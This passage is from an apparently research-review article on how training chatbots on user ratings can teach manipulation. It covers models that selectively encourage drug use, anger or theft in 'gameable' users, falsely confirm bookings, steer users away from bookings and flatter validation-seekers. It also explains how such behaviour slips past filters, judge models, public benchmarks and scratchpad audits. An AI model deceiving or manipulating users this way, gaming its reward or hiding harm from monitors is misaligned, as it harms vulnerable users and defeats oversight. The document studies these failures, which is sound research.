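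Each conversation opened with a memory, a short profile of the user's age, job, history and character traits, like one an assistant might build up from earlier chats. Gameable users had traits suggesting that they depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced by it, while ordinary users had traits suggesting independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In a post on the work, Williams and colleagues report that the proportion of gameable users made almost no difference to how harmfully the model treated them. They suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share of the data. If they are right, a product with more users is at greater risk, since 2% of a large user base supplies plenty of examples.

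To illustrate the targeting, the researchers wrote two versions of one user, with the same history and message but different traits. Mateo, a 35-year-old restaurant owner, has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and asks for help with his anger. When the profile says he is willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model praises him for recognising the harm he has done and suggests working on his stress. When it says he believes the chatbot is infallible, the same model blames his staff and family, tells him to yell more often, and advises that his wife should be more submissive. Because only the traits differ, the pair shows that they caused the change in this case, more cleanly than any comparison of two real users could, but one pair can't show how often this happens.

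A company might miss the problem in its ratings because most of the improvement came from users whom the model was treating well. Training on the 2% mixture raised the model's score from 6.79 to 7.14 among ordinary users and from 4.30 to 6.50 among gameable users. Weighted by group size, the average rose from about 6.74 to 7.13, and gameable users account for only about 0.04 of that 0.39-point gain. By contrast, the version trained only on gameable users scored 1.42 with ordinary users, who would have complained at once.

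Targeting also seems to have been incomplete, since the gameable users gave 6.50 to the model trained on the mixture and 8.61 to the one trained on them alone. Models with similar measured harm can therefore differ considerably in user satisfaction, perhaps because the harm score depends more on whether a reply is harmful than on how enthusiastic it is.

### How subtle the cue can be

Writing "easily convinced" into a user's profile could make gameable users too easy for the model to identify. After reviewers raised a similar concern, Williams and colleagues added four experiments with other cues, each with half of the users gameable.

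In one experiment, the profiles of the two groups differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for ordinary users. The model learned to harm the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first, which slows its discovery of the rewarded behaviour. A model can therefore use any trait that correlates with generous ratings to choose its targets, and an auditor who looks only at users with obvious signs of vulnerability could miss them.

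The other three experiments removed the profile. When the users' opening messages differed fairly clearly, the model again learned faster than it had with profiles of gullibility. When the messages differed only subtly, it struggled to tell the groups apart in a single reply but did better with a second turn, because it could see how the user answered. In the last experiment the opening messages were identical, so the model could infer a user's type only from the user's answer to its first reply. It still learned the harmful behaviour but often misjudged which type of user it was talking to. In the experiments with subtle or identical openings, 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary users were harmful.

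The 20% matters for detection because a model that misjudges people also harms users who dislike the result, and some of them will complain. If the model targeted perfectly, it would harm only people who like the result, and they are unlikely to report it. The 75% is probably a slight underestimate, because the judge did not count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it knew that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that the highest possible score under these conditions is around 90%.

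None of these four experiments used a 2% minority. The 2% result came from profiles that openly described users' characters, whereas half the users were gameable in the experiments with subtle cues. No experiment here tested a small minority with faint cues, the combination most likely in a real product. The theory of targeting suggests that this would be harder to learn, and the researchers also expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are. Later experiments that hide the user's type from the model address this case more directly.

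Williams and colleagues compare targeted behaviour to a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. With targeted behaviour, the trigger is a type of user, and the model learns the behaviour through ordinary training on feedback, without an attacker. They point out that personalisation and a backdoor can look the same from the outside, since both make a model respond differently to different users.

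### Safety data and filtering

Developers might try to keep the benefits of user feedback while reducing the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. Williams and colleagues tested this with two public datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, which made up 75% of the training data in some runs. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the method was not very effective. A likely reason is that the safety examples mostly concern other kinds of requests. They can teach a model to refuse a stranger who asks about weapons without changing which reply a user who wants permission to gamble will rate highest.

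Filtering is a more direct remedy. GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations chosen as good examples and removed any it classified as harmful. The researchers tried several versions, including ones that used a long list of principles, graded harm on a scale, or used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm and worked better than adding safety data, but no version was clearly the best, and combining versions did not reliably yield the benefits of each.

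Williams and colleagues identify two reasons for the failure. One applies to therapy talk and political questions, where the filter removed most of the harmful conversations but the model became harmful anyway. Among the conversations that passed the filter, the slightly more indulgent ones still had higher ratings, and the model extended that pattern well beyond anything in its training examples. In therapy talk, the filter eventually vetoed almost 100% of conversations. So removing every harmful example from the data may not be enough. A developer might also have to make sure that the slightly worse of the acceptable examples don't consistently score higher, which is much harder to guarantee.

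If a filter vetoed nearly every conversation, a developer who watched the veto rate would at least know that something had gone wrong. The veto rate would give a much weaker warning if only a small minority of users were gameable. If 2% of users were gameable and the model harmed only them, even a perfect filter would veto only about 2% of conversations.

In booking assistance and action advice, the filter often failed to recognise the harm. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then steered users away from booking, for instance by dwelling on a doubt they had mentioned. This is arguably harder to detect, because a user who turns up to a restaurant without a reservation finds out about the lie, while a user who has lost interest in going may never suspect anything. The judge model could read the failed tool call and had been told that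 hiding an error from the user counts as deception, so missing information doesn't explain its failure.

Carroll compares the process to "whack a mole". As long as the feedback rewards manipulation, removing one form leaves the incentive for another, and the detectors that caught earlier forms have missed each new one. An audience member asked whether a developer could instead train a model to recognise gameable users and exclude them from the training data. Carroll found the idea interesting, since the trained model can itself identify the traits that mark such users, but had not tested it.

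### Which tests caught the change

Williams and colleagues also gave their trained models three public tests. Higher scores are worse on all three. In the first, the model answers quiz questions, and the user sometimes adds a hint, such as saying they believe a wrong answer is right. The score is the average shift in accuracy the hints cause. In the second, the model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and the score measures how much its tone depends on whether the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the third, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion.

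| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

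The tests detected some changes. Sycophancy in answers rose by half in the model trained only on gameable therapy users and by slightly more in the one trained on political questions, and both became more toxic. But a change of 0.07 would not have revealed that a model had begun to recommend drugs and theft. The model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as before training, and the one trained on action advice scored better than the original on every test.

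The model that targeted 2% of users also scored slightly better than the original. The test questions contain no user profiles, so they lack the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour. When a reader of the researchers' post asked what would happen if the tests included that cue, Williams and colleagues replied that they would expect much worse scores and that the check would be cheap. They also thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly on the stored memories of all its users, though this would probably miss some harmful behaviour.

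The model that had safety data mixed into its training had the most misleading scores. It did far better than the original on all three tests, but its behaviour with gameable therapy users had hardly improved. Such safety data trains a model on the sort of prompt that public tests contain. A company that adds this data and then checks the result with public tests could conclude that it has solved a problem that remains but no longer shows up in the tests.

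Judge models did better when they read conversations from the settings the model had trained in. GPT-4o-mini separated harmful from harmless replies well in therapy conversations and political questions, where the harm was blatant, and less well in booking assistance and action advice, where it was subtle. Williams and colleagues say only the company that trains a model can carry out this check properly. An outsider who doesn't know what the training conversations looked like may never present the right cue.

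The wording of the question also seems to matter a great deal. As a filter, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a reply was harmful, problematic or inappropriate, and it did not flag the steering in booking assistance. GPT-4o-mini also measured that steering for the paper's results, but there it was told to assess how far the chatbot was nudging the user not to book, and how to treat a reply that offered alternatives without mentioning the failure. The same model could therefore detect a tactic that it had missed when the question was general. A specific question helps an auditor who already suspects a particular tactic, but it doesn't help anyone find a tactic that nobody has thought of.

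### What the model wrote in its scratchpad

An auditor might hope to catch manipulation in the reasoning a model writes before it replies. Williams and colleagues gave a scratchpad, a space for notes that the user never sees, to a version of the model trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of the users were gameable. None of its training had involved written reasoning.

Like the replies, the notes varied with the user's traits. Pedro, a user with a methamphetamine addiction, asks whether taking a little would get him through the working week. When his traits mark him as ordinary, the notes contain a plan to explain the danger and find him other ways to stay alert. When his traits mark him as gameable, the plan is to justify his drug use and leave out its consequences. The stated reason is that he needs to feel worthy and hopeful.

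The notes nearly always justified the harmful advice this way, as good for the user, and seldom described the plan as exploitation. The researchers tried to rule out such excuses with a profile in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user painfully. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, sometimes by declaring the doctors wrong and once by misreading the profile to mean that the user would die without it. The remaining attempt was the only case in the analysis where writing out its reasoning led the model away from harmful advice.

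Williams and colleagues call this pattern RL-induced motivated reasoning, where RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training on rewards. The model uses its notes to justify whatever training rewarded, much as people look for reasons to do what they already want to do. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tracked Llama 3 8B during training on other tasks and found that such reasoning became more common as training went on.

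This finding is relevant to whether a model intends to manipulate, but it doesn't settle the question. In a few cases the notes did state an aim to exploit the user's vulnerability or to keep control over the user. However, earlier research had found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so the researchers decline to draw firm conclusions. The scratchpad instructions add further doubt, because they told the model to keep asking itself why it wanted to achieve its goal until it reached the root of its motivation. A model told to do this will write down a motive whether or not that motive influenced its reply. The researchers used such insistent instructions because milder ones had produced only vague claims to be helping the user.

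An auditor who searches the notes for words such as "manipulate" or "deceive" will find some cases and miss many more. In booking assistance, for example, the trained model wrote that mentioning the error would not be helpful, which a hurried reader could take for ordinary tact. Comparing the notes for two users who differ in a single trait is more revealing, because the justification changes with the trait while the user's problem stays the same.

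### Objections to the experiment's realism

The simulated users were gameable because their instructions made them so. A simulator told to want validation will reward it more consistently than any person would, so the experiment provides no evidence about how many real users are like this. Williams and colleagues accept that their feedback does not represent users in general, but argue that it only has to resemble a small minority, because a model can learn to target as few as 2% of users. This is a good argument, but it requires that some real people reward harmful responses reliably enough to affect training, and that the model can distinguish them from other users. The favourite-colour experiment makes the second condition easier to believe, since almost any regular difference would be enough, but the first depends on evidence about real people.

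Another instruction to the simulators probably made harmful behaviour easier to learn. In therapy talk and action advice, it said that users "hate" replies that refuse to engage or sound scripted. This applied to ordinary therapy users as well as gameable ones, and it lowered the ratings of the cautious refusals that safety training tends to produce. Real users often dislike such refusals too, but the instruction removed part of the protection that the starting model would otherwise have had.

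The Llama model was also small, even for 2024, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The researchers repeated the main experiments on three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again increased significantly. They had spent less effort adjusting the training for these models and regard the results as a lower bound. They also expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because their own method explores so little. That is plausible for the ability to manipulate, but it is less clear that a larger commercial model would learn the same behaviour, since it would have had more extensive safety training and would learn from many other rewards at the same time. In these experiments, only the added safety data and the filters competed with user approval.

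The researchers chose the four settings because they expected trouble in them, and some features are artificial. No real booking tool fails every time, and people don't always feel good after making risky choices. In the earlier version of the paper, Williams and colleagues call the action-advice setting unrealistic. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible circumstances, and that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real products. In booking assistance, the constant failure is a smaller weakness than the short conversations. The chatbot can always see whether the tool has failed, so it has a perfect cue for when to lie, and rarer failures would slow the learning without removing the incentive. But because the conversations are short, the simulated user rates the false confirmation immediately, before discovering that there is no booking, whereas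 a real customer could come back the next day and give a thumbs-down.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is some evidence that the training contributed, but it is weak, because those platforms also offer companion characters with their own personas and may attract more vulnerable users, and either could be a cause.

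The experiment is strong evidence that training on gameable feedback can produce manipulation and targeting in a safety-trained model. It compares the same model before and after training, the ratings rewarded the harmful behaviour, and the result holds for several models and two training methods. It provides very little evidence about how common such behaviour is in products people use.

### Apology, flattery and guilt

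Of the three tactics that an observer can recognise, flattery is the only one that the experiment clearly produced. The trained model called the chef amazing and described the pharmacist's plan to steal as clever. In the mixed runs, it reserved such praise for users whose traits marked them as gameable. The experiment could not show whether a model can also learn to time its flattery, because each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply and the simulator rated every reply, so no moment was better for praise than another. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two turns.

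Strategic apology did not appear, and training on booking assistance may have made the model less likely to apologise. In one example, the model's notes before training included a plan to apologise for the inconvenience caused by an error. After training, it planned to avoid mentioning the error. Apologising would have meant admitting the error, and these users disliked errors. An experiment to test whether a model can learn to apologise for effect would need users who already know about the failure and respond better to a warm apology than to a correction.

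Guilt induction did not appear either, but the experiment offered little opportunity for it. The researchers' judge scored conversations for deception, gaslighting, encouragement and general manipulation, but not separately for appeals to guilt. Some simulated users could end a conversation early, when a guilt-inducing plea might work, but the longest conversations in the main experiments had only two turns. The closest example is in the notes about Pedro, which give "to keep him coming back to therapy" as a reason for validating his beliefs. The reply that followed encouraged him warmly and did not mention the chatbot's feelings.

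## Experiments with mixed groups of users, and how far simulated users resemble people

Most of the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment revealed their weaknesses in a profile or an opening message, and the model learned to treat them differently from everyone else. Real users often don't say what they hope to hear. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister may want advice, a chance to vent, or confirmation that the sister was wrong, and the description can read the same in each case. A model that can't tell these users apart might ignore the ones who want confirmation, or become more likely to side with everyone.

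### Training on a simulated user's feelings

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on a mixed group of this kind, using reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The assistant was the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users. Each user has a persona, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how that user would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. A conversation lasts at most ten turns and stops early if the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

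The rewards are "verifiable" in the sense that anyone can trace a change in the score to the simulator's written reasoning, but a higher score doesn't show that the reply helped the user. Of the 500 training users, 66 wanted the assistant to agree that they were not at fault, and hearing this can make such users feel better even if it is false. Others wanted help reflecting on their own part in the situation.

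Training raised the assistant's average score on a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user from 13.3 to 79.2, while its mathematics score fell only slightly. Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in each reply. Praise became much more common, and so did "deep empathy", a category that includes agreeing with the user by sharing a similar experience. The average change in the user's emotion after praise went from negative to strongly positive. The researchers take these changes as signs of genuine empathy, but well-timed flattery would produce the same pattern. The average doesn't show whether the model learned to praise more convincingly or learned when praise works. This also isn't a clear case of a learned tactic, because Wang and colleagues prompted the model to improve its friend's mood.

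The researchers argue that varied users and traceable scores reduce reward hacking, and they show that the gains did not come just from longer replies. Neither safeguard would catch a model that scores well by endorsing whatever users did. The researchers also tried a stricter simulator, which accepted 33% of the assistant's strategies instead of 52% and expressed its feelings less openly. Training with it produced worse assistants, even when they were tested with the stricter users. Developers who choose simulated users based on such results will tend to pick ones that are easier to please.

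*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained models on less cooperative users. Across 480 conversations, simulated users gaslit the assistant, escalated, or pressed it for unconditional validation. The strongest RLVER model scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It also detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often, but showed no measurable improvement in tracking their emotional states. The results suggest that RLVER's gains persist with difficult users, at least with simulators of the same family. However, the audit did not examine whether the model endorsed users who were at fault, and a model also needs the ability to detect hidden intentions to target users for manipulation.

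### Varying the share of validation-seekers

Zhang and colleagues used RLVER's environment to test how the mix of users affects the model. They count 24.6% of RLVER's users as validation-seekers, who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. This group is presumably broader than the 66 users above. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ten times, varying only the share of validation-seekers (0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%). The model could not see any user's goal.

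They then tested each model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on whether they were in the wrong. The community had found half of these posters at fault. Two judge models labelled a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, so a reply could be warm without being an endorsement. Two people labelled 150 replies, and where they agreed with each other, each judge model gave the same label at least 96% of the time.

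Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34–36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised the rate by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to another. Among posters who asked for honesty, the rise was only 1.1 points per 10 according to a third, more lenient judge, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Results also varied considerably between individual runs. When posters asked for honesty, the rise was smaller in one model trained with 50% validation-seekers than in one trained with 24.6%.

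### Discrimination and criterion

A model might endorse more people at fault because it no longer distinguishes them from other people. Or it might distinguish them as well as before but require less before endorsing anyone. Signal-detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, and F the share of at-fault posters. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

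d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Discrimination, d′, measures how differently the model treats the two groups. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall bias against endorsing anyone, so a lower value means that it endorses more readily. The first row of this table uses the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured before training, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

| Case | Endorses when not at fault (H) | Endorses when at fault (F) | d′ | c |
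|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower criterion | 77% | 52% | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| Weaker discrimination | 61% | 52% | 0.23 | −0.16 |

Both hypothetical models endorse 52% of the people at fault, but one still separates the groups as well as the original did, while the other has lost most of the difference between them. An investigator who looks only at the rate for at-fault posters can't tell which change has happened.

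Zhang and colleagues' models resembled the case with the lower criterion. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered the criterion (c) by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other. Discrimination did not fall and may have risen slightly, so the change was a threshold shift. Endorsement of posters who were not at fault also rose, from 61% before training to 67–78% in the models trained on RLVER's own mix.

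The calculation assumes that the evidence of fault follows two normal curves of equal width, and one pair of rates per model isn't enough to test that assumption. Reddit's verdicts are also debatable, but every model answered the same posts, so a questionable verdict would affect the models before and after training alike.

The distinction matters for detection because a threshold shift does not single out particular users. An investigator who searches one model's conversations for users it treats unusually well may find nothing. The investigator would see the change only by comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint, or its responses with an independent judgement of who was at fault. The distinction also matters for remedies, because teaching the model to recognise fault would not address a threshold shift. The model still distinguishes the two groups as well as it did before.

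### Whether the users caused the shift

Models trained with more validation-seekers also drifted further from the starting model, which might have caused the extra endorsement. Zhang and colleagues compared checkpoints at equal KL divergence and found that the share of validation-seekers still affected endorsement. Without validation-seekers, no checkpoint's endorsement rate changed by more than 3 percentage points, however far the checkpoint had drifted.

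They also replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the whole conversation. The model that gave this rating had no access to the user's goal or emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, models trained with 50% validation-seekers still gave 13.1 points more endorsement than models trained with none. The gap under the emotion reward was 17.4 points. The rating correlated strongly with the emotion score, probably because users' messages show when they are pleased. Hiding users' wishes from the grader is therefore not enough to remove the incentive.

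The runs without validation-seekers are a valuable control because training with simulated users can change a model in ways the users never encourage. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained a model to reproduce what it would have written if it had seen a simulated user's feedback. The users praised refusals and never pressed for compliance, yet the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 55%. This was not feedback gaming, because the feedback was extra context and not a reward. Still, a change after training with simulated users is not, by itself, evidence that the users rewarded it.

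If validation-seekers cause the shift, a developer might add a penalty for endorsement. Zhang and colleagues tried several such penalties, with inconsistent results. One version removed all the extra endorsement in one run, part of it in another and none in a third. They did not test the exact penalty Shapira and colleagues derived. They suggest auditing the mix of users or adding users who reward being challenged, though they did not test the second idea.

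### Asking for honesty and stating a goal

Zhang and colleagues tested whether users could reduce flattery by asking for a frank answer. They added a request to the posts that the model say directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across the six models trained on 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with the request and 12.7 points without it. The researchers estimate that the request blocked 13% of the rise, with a 95% interval from −18% to 34%. The request therefore gave no measurable protection, though a modest benefit is still possible. It had barely changed the untrained model's answers either, so there was little protection for training to remove.

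When the model could read users' goals during training, it mostly learned to target users who wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who stated that goal, whether or not they were at fault. When posters stated other goals, it endorsed those at fault less often than the original model did. The reward and the mix of users were unchanged, so whether the model could see the goal determined which behaviour it learned. Its endorsements still tracked fault no more closely than the original model's did.

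One run identified each type of user by an arbitrary tag instead of a stated goal, and the model did not learn targeting. This seems to conflict with Williams and colleagues' finding that a user's favourite colour was enough for a model to learn it. But the model in the tag run settled into a different way of earning reward, so this single run doesn't show that a cue has to be meaningful.

### Benchmarks and released models

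Three public benchmarks failed to detect the shift. The validation score in ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, barely rose in any trained model and fell in some. That score counts most warm replies as validating, even when they also tell posters what they did wrong. On SycophancyEval, which tests whether models give in to users' opinions and challenges, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original, although their endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers. A threshold shift, unlike targeting, needs no cue to trigger it, so the benchmarks missed it because they measured something else, not because they lacked a cue.

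Zhang and colleagues then compared released empathetic models with their base models, using at-fault posters who asked for honesty. They had preregistered a prediction that RLVER-GRPO and MINT-4B would both endorse these posters more often than their base models did, but the prediction failed. RLVER-GRPO's endorsement rate rose by 3.1 or 5.6 points, depending on the judge, but MINT-4B's fell by 0.4 points according to one judge and rose by 2.6 according to the other.

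Both judges found higher rates in five of the six usable models than in their base models. The largest rise was for Kardia-R1, which one judge put at 64%, compared with 30% for its base model. The researchers excluded a seventh model because it cut off about a fifth of its replies. These results are consistent with a wider problem but are weak evidence about its cause, because the released models differ from their base models in data, rewards and training methods. Three of the five models with higher rates are also versions of RLVER, so they are not independent examples.

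### Competing for a simulated audience

Training can also reward a message for beating a rival message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 people with different biographies chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained each model on the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the reasons the audience gave. The researchers instructed the models to remain truthful.

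The table gives the percentage of messages in which a judge model found harmful features, before and after training with the second method.

| Feature | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
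| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen on social media, or about 3 percentage points. Several other changes are well under one point. Human annotators checked the judge on only 20 examples of each feature, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate larger than these smaller changes. A constant false-alarm rate would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but training might have made the messages more like those the judge wrongly flags.

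The results also depended on the audience. When the researchers replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou suggest that populism and exaggerated marketing appeal broadly, while other harmful messages may work only on people with particular views or experiences. They also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge to penalise a fabrication.

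To test whether the gains would transfer to people, participants were asked to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which closely matched its advantage with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that training with simulated shoppers can make a model's descriptions more appealing to real ones. It doesn't show that misrepresentation made them more appealing, because Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by only about 0.3 points, far too little to explain a 6-point advantage.

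### How simulated users differ from people

These experiments rely on language models to behave like people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o does this. The researchers asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four versions of an assistant, without knowing which was which, and to rank them. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated preferences for AI behaviour.

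The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions almost exactly, with a correlation of at least 0.98, though a high correlation is not very surprising with only four items. They were much worse at predicting what a particular person would choose. Simulated users that held their own conversations picked the same favourite as their human counterparts in 32% of trials, and those that read the person's actual conversations did so in 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings matched their top-ranked choice 68.8% of the time.

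The simulated users also strongly favoured whichever version they saw first. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first version best in 44.9% of trials and the last in only 7.2%, while people slightly preferred the last. This matters for any experiment in which a simulated audience compares messages, including El and Zou's. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise, but it doesn't make the choices more like people's. RLVER avoids this bias because its users react to one reply at a time.

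The conversations differed even more. A judge model scored users' sycophancy towards the assistant from 1 to 10, counting excessive praise, unwarranted agreement and attempts to get validation. People averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. Simulated users also disclosed more about themselves, repeated details from their profiles and wrote in a more polished style. As a group, they were much less varied than the people they imitated, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing.

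Kirk and colleagues also examined how users and assistants influenced each other from turn to turn. After a person became one point more sycophantic, the assistant's next reply was about 0.15 points more sycophantic, after accounting for how sycophantic the assistant had already been. With simulated users, the next reply was about 0.08 points less sycophantic. A more sycophantic assistant tended to make the user more sycophantic too, by about the same amount for people and simulated users.

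### Conclusions that depend on realism

The central causal finding doesn't depend on the simulated users being realistic. They supplied the reward, so changing their preferences and observing how the model changes is a valid test of how training responds. The contrast between hidden and stated goals is equally secure within Zhang and colleagues' setting. The finding that the public benchmarks failed to reveal the shift is also secure, since the posts that did reveal it came from real people.

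There is also direct evidence that people reward some of the same behaviour. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the odds that a person would rank an assistant best rose by about 18% with a one-point increase in its sycophancy, after accounting for length and other traits. The effect was similar for simulated users. Models fine-tuned on participants' earlier ratings were half a point more sycophantic on the ten-point scale. These results make it more plausible that real users could cause a shift in the same direction.

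The size of any shift is much less certain. The estimate of 3 to 4 points depends on how consistently the simulated validation-seekers rewarded endorsement, and real people may be less consistent. The real share of validation-seekers may also be very different from 24.6%. Kirk and colleagues' experiment gives only limited evidence about that share. In it, 90% of people received the lowest possible score for sycophancy towards the assistant, which might suggest that few wanted validation, but the score depends on what people write, and Zhang and colleagues' users kept their wish for validation private. Kirk and colleagues' participants were also talking to an assistant for a study, and someone who has just had a quarrel may want something different.

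Targeting is probably easier to learn in simulation than in a first conversation with a real person. Simulated users repeat their profiles and volunteer personal details, which gives a model more clues about who will reward a tactic. When real users reveal less, a threshold shift seems more likely than targeting. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could still learn targeting, because those conversations could supply the missing clues.

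Conclusions about timing are even weaker. To learn when to flatter or apologise, a model has to learn how users respond over several turns, but Kirk and colleagues found that the pattern of influence between user and assistant can reverse in simulation. Their fairly simple simulator followed a written profile, and RLVER's, which reasons about emotions and hidden goals, may be more realistic. Even so, a tactic that works on a simulated user at a particular moment might fail with a person, and the simulator might never reward a tactic that works on people.

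Experiments with simulated users may underestimate the incentive for guilt induction. People in Kirk and colleagues' experiment were more likely to prefer an assistant that presented itself as a companion and tried to build an emotional connection. Simulated users who held their own conversations valued this significantly less, and according to the reported estimates, it gave an assistant no advantage with them. Guilt-tripping a user by claiming that the assistant will be lonely depends on that kind of connection, so an assistant trained on simulated users might not learn the tactic even if training on real users would reward it.

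## What happened when models were trained on real people's ratings

Real people's ratings avoid a weakness of simulated users, which reward whatever their instructions favour. But people seldom explain why they preferred a reply, so researchers have to infer the reasons from the replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an influential early attempt in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

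### What crowdworkers rewarded

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, the collection of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then used these features to predict which reply the crowdworker had chosen, and was right for 71.3% of the pairs held out from its training. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right for about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture much of what a reward model can learn from these choices.

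No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped a reply win. This mild preference for agreement fits the small margin that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured in the same dataset. They found a stronger preference when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. The margin was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

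Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant, which was trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared truthful replies with sycophantic ones that argued for the mistake. The reward model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

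Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the false beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so the test measured how well outsiders recognise a good argument for a falsehood. It provides little evidence of how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to whether they liked a piece of work. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, that reply was less likely to repeat a user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began.

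### Wrong answers that look right

A reply can also win approval by looking more correct than it is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to do this, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), picks one of two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

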